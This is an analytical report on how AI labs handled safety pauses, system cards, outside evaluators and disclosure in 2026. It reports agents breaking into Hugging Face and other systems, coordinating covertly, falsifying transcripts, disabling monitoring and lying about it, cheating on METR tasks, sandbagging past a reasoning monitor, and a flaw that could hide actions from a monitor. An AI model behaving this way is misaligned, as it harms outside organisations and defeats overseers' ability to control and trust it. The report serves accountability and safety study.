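On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at that level, so the pause followed the framework fairly closely.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Both steps followed the attack on Hugging Face. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, rather than what has gone wrong in training, so managers seem to have had a good deal of choice over the pauses.

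OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later began releasing it to a limited group of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. The case bears on Karnofsky's argument because OpenAI admitted to the most serious capability level in its framework. Perhaps it found the admission easier because it could add safeguards and carry on, whereas Anthropic had expected its own higher levels to mean a long pause. The summer's attack would also have made a denial hard to believe.

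OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to an incident rather than a capability threshold. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would decide when to resume.

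OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in some highly capable models, so it may have supported the decision. Gray Swan's safety tracker included a GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so OpenAI had evidently continued the series.

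Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It also halted cybersecurity tests run by outside parties, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had promised to delay development in two situations, and neither applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this obliges it only to consider a pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the interruption did not keep it out of the market for long.

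In February, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. So far he has been mostly right. OpenAI did stop on its own, but only for weeks. It stopped largely because something had already gone wrong, whereas safety frameworks were supposed to make labs act beforehand.

### Why competition weakens a promise made alone

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause work on a risky model. The invented numbers below combine each lab's profits with its interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Lab A's payoff comes first in each pair.

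| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Lab A continues** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both labs would rather pause together than race. But Lab A gets 2 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both continue and each gets 3.

If Lab A has promised to pause and would lose 3 in reputation by breaking its word, it will keep the promise, because continuing would leave it with 5 instead of 6 if Lab B pauses, and with 0 instead of 1 if Lab B continues. If the market then grows and every number in the table doubles, Lab A gains 4 by continuing, so the loss of 3 in reputation no longer deters it.

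Lab A may rewrite its promise before the market grows. If it explains the change carefully, it might lose only 1 in reputation, which is less than the 2 it gains by continuing. A lab that expects to lose out by keeping its promise therefore has good reason to revise it early.

Investors add to the pressure. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that labs would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the companies paying for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, even at a lab that began with good intentions.

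Labs can do better with conditional promises. If two labs each promise to pause as long as the other does, and each would lose 3 by cheating, both can pause and get a payoff of 6. This only works if each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are conditional in this way, and it admits it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

Karnofsky doubts that the table describes the industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A joint pause might be worth only 2 to such a company, because it would be stuck in second place, so it would prefer the race, which is worth 3. Exchanging promises would not change that preference, so only a rule imposed from outside could stop it from racing.

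People also disagree about whether a lab that paused alone would make the world safer. Anthropic argues that if careful labs stop, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Williams and Freund reply that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky thinks a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded in the political climate of early 2026, but could be right in other circumstances.

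The table also suggests why labs did pause that summer. After a public incident, a lab that continues risks lawsuits and a second embarrassment, so pausing may be the better choice even if competitors don't pause. Labs therefore have a reason to stop after visible failures, but much less reason to stop for dangers that only their own staff have seen.

### Do revisable policies help labs learn?

Some of Anthropic's revisions do look like lessons from experience. In 2023 it promised to test its models every three months, but found that this made staff prioritise frequent tests over better ones, so it changed the interval to six months. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new dangers or give false alarms. A lab that could never correct such mistakes would waste effort on them, and Karnofsky fears that its staff would start following the letter of the rules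 rather than their purpose.

Some revisions have strengthened Anthropic's policy. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic required itself to disclose when it had removed material from a public Risk Report. But the July revision also cut the number of employees entitled to see the complete report from everyone with ordinary clearance to a minimum of 200. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

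Changes to the thresholds are harder to judge. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in both April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. This fits the stated aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross, and crossing it is one of the conditions for compulsory outside review.

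On 26 May Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed that threshold. The timing does not show that the new wording changed the result. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so readers can compare the versions, but they cannot rerun the assessment under the old wording.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, because version 3.0 of the policy took him about a year of work, almost none of it visible to the public. A lab could give several months' notice before loosening a rule and apply the old rule to any model already in training. It could then still revise its policy as it learned, and look less as if it were acting for convenience. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board must consult the Trust and approve any change, but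 the company can publish the change on the day it takes effect.

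## What can a system card tell an outsider?

The public usually learns from a system card whether a lab thinks a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework. Cards contain much useful detail, including results that embarrass the lab. But the lab chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean, so a careful reader can often follow the lab's reasoning without being able to check it.

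### Two cards from September 2026

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" for biological and chemical weapons, and below "High" for AI self-improvement.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general instruction. In one test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser without suggesting how. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

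Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI has not named the browser because its makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. That is a good reason, but without the name, outsiders can't tell whether the browser finding conflicts with Irregular's.

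OpenAI also tested Astra for misalignment by planting decoy targets beside extremely hard hacking tasks of the kind that led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI then simulated 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own staff's work, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

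Britain's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results. It simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. It attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

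The rest of the card is largely about safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, screens conversations with separate models, monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and gives vetted users wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It also reported that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

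### From a test score to a threshold

OpenAI published more of the numbers behind its biological rating, so outsiders can trace that judgement more easily. A model is rated High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is rated Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention. The table shows Astra's scores and the level OpenAI treats as a sign of danger. Scores in brackets count refusals as correct answers.

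| Threshold | Test | Astra's score | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% (63.1%) | 31% |
| High | Fixing published lab protocols | 41.4% (45.4%) | 54% |
| High | Hands-on lab knowledge | 63.3% (90.0%) | 80% |
| High | Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% (63.5%) | 36.4% |
| Critical | Packaging of viral vectors | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Critical | Effects of protein mutations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
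| Critical | Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Critical | Virus evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI first had to choose the tests. It assumes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical lab skill, and that one of an expert's main obstacles is designing new pathogens. Outsiders can argue with those assumptions, but they cannot inspect most of the questions or find out whether OpenAI tried other tests and dropped them. There is a reason to keep the questions secret, since a model could learn the answers if they were published.

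Testers then had to draw out what the model can do. OpenAI tried various prompts and tools, and for some of the Critical tests it also used a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. It describes the scores as a lower bound. OpenAI also let SecureBio test a helpful-only version, but ordinary readers of the card have no access to one, so they can't check how much more a determined expert would get from it.

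A test that OpenAI is retiring shows how misleading a low score can be. Astra had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0% and Sol 7.6%. Astra was probably approaching the task in the wrong way, so its score is a poor measure of what it knows.

Refusals made the biggest difference on hands-on lab knowledge. Astra scored below the 80% warning level on its actual answers, but exceeded it when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. If OpenAI had excluded the refused questions, the score would have been about 86%, still above the warning level. OpenAI's choice was cautious and reasonable, but outsiders can't see which answers it counted as refusals.

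OpenAI also set the warning levels. It based the levels for the High tests on experts' scores on the same questions. For the Critical tests, it relied heavily on internal discussion and outside advice, including a survey of 14 experts for three of those tests. It calls these levels preliminary. Without the survey answers, a reader cannot tell whether many experts wanted a lower level.

Finally, OpenAI had to weigh the results. It treated Astra as High as a precaution because the model passed three of the four High tests, and kept it below Critical because it passed none of the four Critical tests. We can't tell from the scores alone what OpenAI would have concluded if Astra had passed one or two of the Critical tests. OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient, based on an internal report that the public has seen only in summary.

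SecureBio's work provides a partial check. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, 57.8%, which supports the High rating. SecureBio also saw gains on longer biology tasks, but its published results do not show whether OpenAI set the Critical level correctly.

Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 is harder to follow from its card's summary, which says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Readers therefore have to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, and if Anthropic was wrong about that model, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi questioned a similar judgement about an earlier model, which Anthropic had marked down partly because it checked its own work unproductively and over-engineered its answers.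 A skilled user might be able to correct such habits.

### When the model suspects a test

All of this assumes that models behave normally during tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

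OpenAI found signs of the same awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the real work they came from. When it left out every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, unless Astra often noticed it was being tested without writing that down.

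OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly, though it reports no case of Astra doing so without being told to. Still, the admission is remarkable because the same document reports reassuringly low scores on biological weapons.

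Tests for scheming may be getting better. In 2025 the AI Security Institute complained that many of them relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Apollo's exercise with Astra included 20,000 control runs.

### How cheating changes one number

The nonprofit evaluator METR produces one of the best-known measures of AI ability, a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June, it found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

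| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | — |

The numbers differ because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten hard tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the attempts with cheating are excluded. With Sol, excluding those attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

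Each rule can be defended. A customer wants to know how often the model does the job properly, so cheating should count as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do without cheating might prefer to leave those attempts out, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust, but a lab could quote 11.3 hours to make its model look less dangerous or 270 hours to impress investors.

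METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, so even the outside evaluator depended on the lab for some of its evidence.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, labs released some important models without a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card only in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April and said it would not write a system card because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. When a card is published late, people are already using the model, and the card's findings can no longer influence the release.

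OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their system cards more promptly, and California has required large developers to publish a report at release since January 2026. Both September cards are dated the day of release. But a card published on time can still be incomplete. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable. It also removed a chart it considered confusing, and later corrected health scores affected by a faulty test setup. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice.

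Labs can also release updates without a new system card, as Google did with Deep Think in February. The cards vary in quality too. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* compares labs' cards so that readers can look for gaps in what they report.

A card written for release also comes too late for a model that is dangerous inside the lab, as the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack were. Anthropic tries to fill this gap with periodic Risk Reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes unreleased models. In Astra's card, OpenAI describes the controls it now applies to internal use, such as monitoring all work in which Astra uses tools.

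Publishing more system cards has not made the industry more open overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and several secretive companies that year. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens after release. System cards contain little about most of these topics, so a lab can publish a detailed card and still get a middling score.

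### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can try tests the lab did not think of or would rather not run. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks and Apollo's doubts about its own results made Astra's card more informative than it would have been with OpenAI's tests alone. Outside evaluators can also say what they were unable to examine.

Most outside evaluators work under conditions set by the lab. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, which it understood to cover only confidential information. But OpenAI could still have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

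Time is another limit. Apollo had three days, and the AI Security Institute could not finish its tests of whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving.

The funding problem is harder to fix. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and a lab that pays for its own evaluation could choose a more agreeable firm next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). An evaluator that refuses the labs' money avoids this financial pressure, but it still needs their permission for access.

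### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as an employee. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's agents.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Testers with access only to the finished model would have struggled to find that one. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not say what it had removed. OpenAI told them it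 had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture's size may make it less dependent on Anthropic than a small firm would be, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

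The labs and evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both labs were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

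On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

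METR was then the only evaluator with this much freedom. Some others could publish without permission but saw less. SecureBio and others did narrower reviews and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Even so, the arrangement with METR is the best evidence so far that either lab meant its pledge, because Anthropic gave up its veto before it knew what METR would find.

OpenAI's progress has been slower and messier. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the firings, embedded evaluators learn much less if staff won't talk to them.

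On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI gives the evaluators selected models, data and records according to what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord it signed in September and doesn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

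Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The rules are tighter for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

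## What did labs reveal when their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems?

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all gained access to systems they should not have. Unlike system card releases, these incidents happened at times the labs didn't choose. Whether or not the law required a report, each lab had to decide what to tell the people affected and the public, and how soon.

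### Who found out, and when

The table lists the main cases. A dash marks a detail that is unclear.

| Event | Date | Who discovered it | When the lab knew | Affected party told | Public told | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI linked its agents to an attack that Hugging Face had announced |
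| OpenAI agents get into Australia's Medicare portal | June | — | — | 10 September | By 2 October | — |
| OpenAI agents post messages on a German wiki | — | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | Weeks before 5 September | — | 4 September by the researchers, 5 September by OpenAI | The researchers' report |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | OpenAI | — | — | Late September | OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour |
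| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic's own announcement, nine days after OpenAI's |
| Meta's case | — | — | — | — | August | — |
| Google's case | A test in May | — | — | — | September | A press report |

Hugging Face was the first to discover the July attack, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through an improvised message board. On 16 July the company announced that an AI agent had attacked it and said it had informed law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

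According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. After comparing findings, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

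OpenAI's disclosures leave some doubt about who discovered the activity. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered it. According to the California Attorney General, however, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report partly supports both versions, because OpenAI's own alert started its investigation, but information from Hugging Face helped establish the link to the attack.

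OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it realised that its agents had got into Hugging Face's systems, telling the company that day and the public the next day. But the agents had got in nine days before OpenAI realised it, and by then OpenAI had received several warnings that its agents were out of control.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before agents entered Hugging Face. Counted from 26 May, OpenAI took 56 days to tell the public it had a problem.

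The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A lab can promptly publish everything its leaders know and still leave the public uninformed if warnings do not reach those leaders.

The delays in the other cases are longer and harder to interpret. The Australian government heard about the Medicare break-in 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on the date in June. Anthropic disclosed its cases 91 to 120 days after the first of them, and Google confirmed its own 93 to 152 days after the test. These figures combine the time a lab took to notice with the time it then kept quiet, so a long delay could reflect poor monitoring, reluctance to talk, or both. Labs could help outsiders separate the two by publishing the date when any employee first saw signs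 of trouble.

In July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, so either the July account missed a case or a new one had happened since.

### The wiki OpenAI did not mention

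OpenAI's silence about its agents' use of a German website is much harder to excuse as slow detection. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

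The episode also makes an earlier reassurance from OpenAI look less complete. On 28 July the company said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, though it mentioned "a small number of cases" in which agents had used exposed login details elsewhere. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. These notices covered a wider range of misbehaviour, including anything that might have made an online service less available. The July statement may therefore have been accurate at the time, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that there was little else to report.

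### What OpenAI volunteered about the attack

OpenAI's technical report is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own failure. Its timeline begins in April and often gives times to the minute. OpenAI admits that agents took administrator-level control of part of its own network on 19 July. It also reports that on 26 May, in unrelated work, agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

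OpenAI admitted that an alert was ignored in June and that its own network was compromised, both of which outsiders would have struggled to discover. These admissions are good evidence of the company's candour, but they also support the main accusation against it, that it kept testing dangerous models after its controls had failed.

OpenAI corrected its account as it learned more. On 21 July it wrote that one of the models was a "pre-release" model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that silently changing the claims would have been a failure of public reporting, but that dated corrections are not, because they let readers see what the companies knew and when.

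### The outside inquiry

METR and Redwood Research published a second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Their joint report also improved on OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motives. In July OpenAI had written that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In a post the same day, OpenAI gave a similar explanation and added that 93% of the tasks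 discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

An agent trying to deceive an examiner also has an incentive to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. Investigators who rely on transcripts will therefore have to check them against other data, which makes it harder to produce a quick and complete account of an agent's attack.

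The evaluators' visit to OpenAI was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked about gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

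But OpenAI decided which questions the evaluators could investigate. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in on OpenAI's own network. It also excluded its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner or told the public earlier.

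OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a tough report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their frankness is admirable, but they still depend on labs for future access, whereas air-crash investigators do not need an airline's invitation.

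Soon after the attack, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has since adopted a version of the logging, but it still decides when outsiders may investigate.

### Regular reports and the missing cases

On 16 September, OpenAI published the voluntary policy it had promised eleven days earlier for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. The policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

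The October reports are better evidence that the policy works. On 20 October, OpenAI described two agents that had interfered with monitoring inside the company, one on 3 October and the other on 6 October. OpenAI noticed each incident the day it happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), so it published 17 and 14 days after discovering them. One agent had removed monitoring from software it was moving, then gave a false answer when someone asked about it. No outside party was harmed, and OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

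OpenAI gained little by publishing these cases except a reputation for honesty, and gave its critics fresh evidence that its controls did not work.

Still, the six reports from September and two from October cover only a fraction of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General, admitted to his office. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure counts cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident can affect several organisations or none.

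Responding to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the Associated Press that its effort since July had been "extensive and transparent", and cited the new policy as one example. The company also argued in its defence that every major lab has the same problem. This is supported by METR's research, which documented dozens of similar incidents across the industry.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI's agents are uniquely unruly, but it does not explain why the public cannot see a list of the 80 cases. A list of only each case's date, severity and number of organisations affected would give attackers very little they could use.

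### Reasons to wait

A lab may need time to find out what happened. The Hugging Face attack left so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first statement, which seems reasonable for an attack of that size. But it had published the basic facts within a day of linking its agents to the attack, and marked its findings as preliminary. An unfinished investigation therefore doesn't justify months of silence, because a first statement can leave questions open.

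Security is a better reason to withhold details, at least until the flaw is fixed. OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker of the affected software on 6 July and later worked with it on repairs. It also left one of the affected organisations unnamed in its technical report. OpenAI took both precautions and still told the public that the attack had happened.

Labs can also reasonably want to tell victims first, so that the victims can change their passwords before the break-in becomes public. OpenAI told Hugging Face first, which delayed the public announcement by only a day. Contacting every victim takes longer when an incident affects many organisations, but a lab could publish the number affected while it is still contacting them. In the Medicare case, giving the victim time to protect itself can explain only the delay after 10 September, because the Australian government did not know about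 the break-in before then.

Governments may also have a claim to early notice. The National (2026) reported that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it was still unclear whether the company had told US federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's cybersecurity office had replied to the newspaper's questions.

### Whether owning up paid

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and acknowledged the wiki after outsiders had exposed it. Google confirmed its case after a press report. Anthropic's July announcement and OpenAI's disclosure about US government websites appear more voluntary, although by then the Hugging Face attack had given journalists and officials good reason to look for similar cases. Only OpenAI's October reports clearly concern events that outsiders were unlikely to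 discover.

OpenAI got some credit for cooperating. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked the company in its first statement and said he strongly believed it had meant no harm. Wijk and colleagues praised it for bringing in outsiders early. But critics used its admissions against it. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites the October monitoring cases and November research in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

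Some of the anger was about what OpenAI had not disclosed. On 9 September, four days after the company admitted to the wiki episode, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about "a more sprawling and significant campaign" by its agents than it had disclosed. The letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) also objects to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing. California's lawsuit accuses the company of concealment as well as of the attack itself. Nobody can say how OpenAI would have fared if it had disclosed everything at once, or if it had disclosed much less and kept the rest secret.

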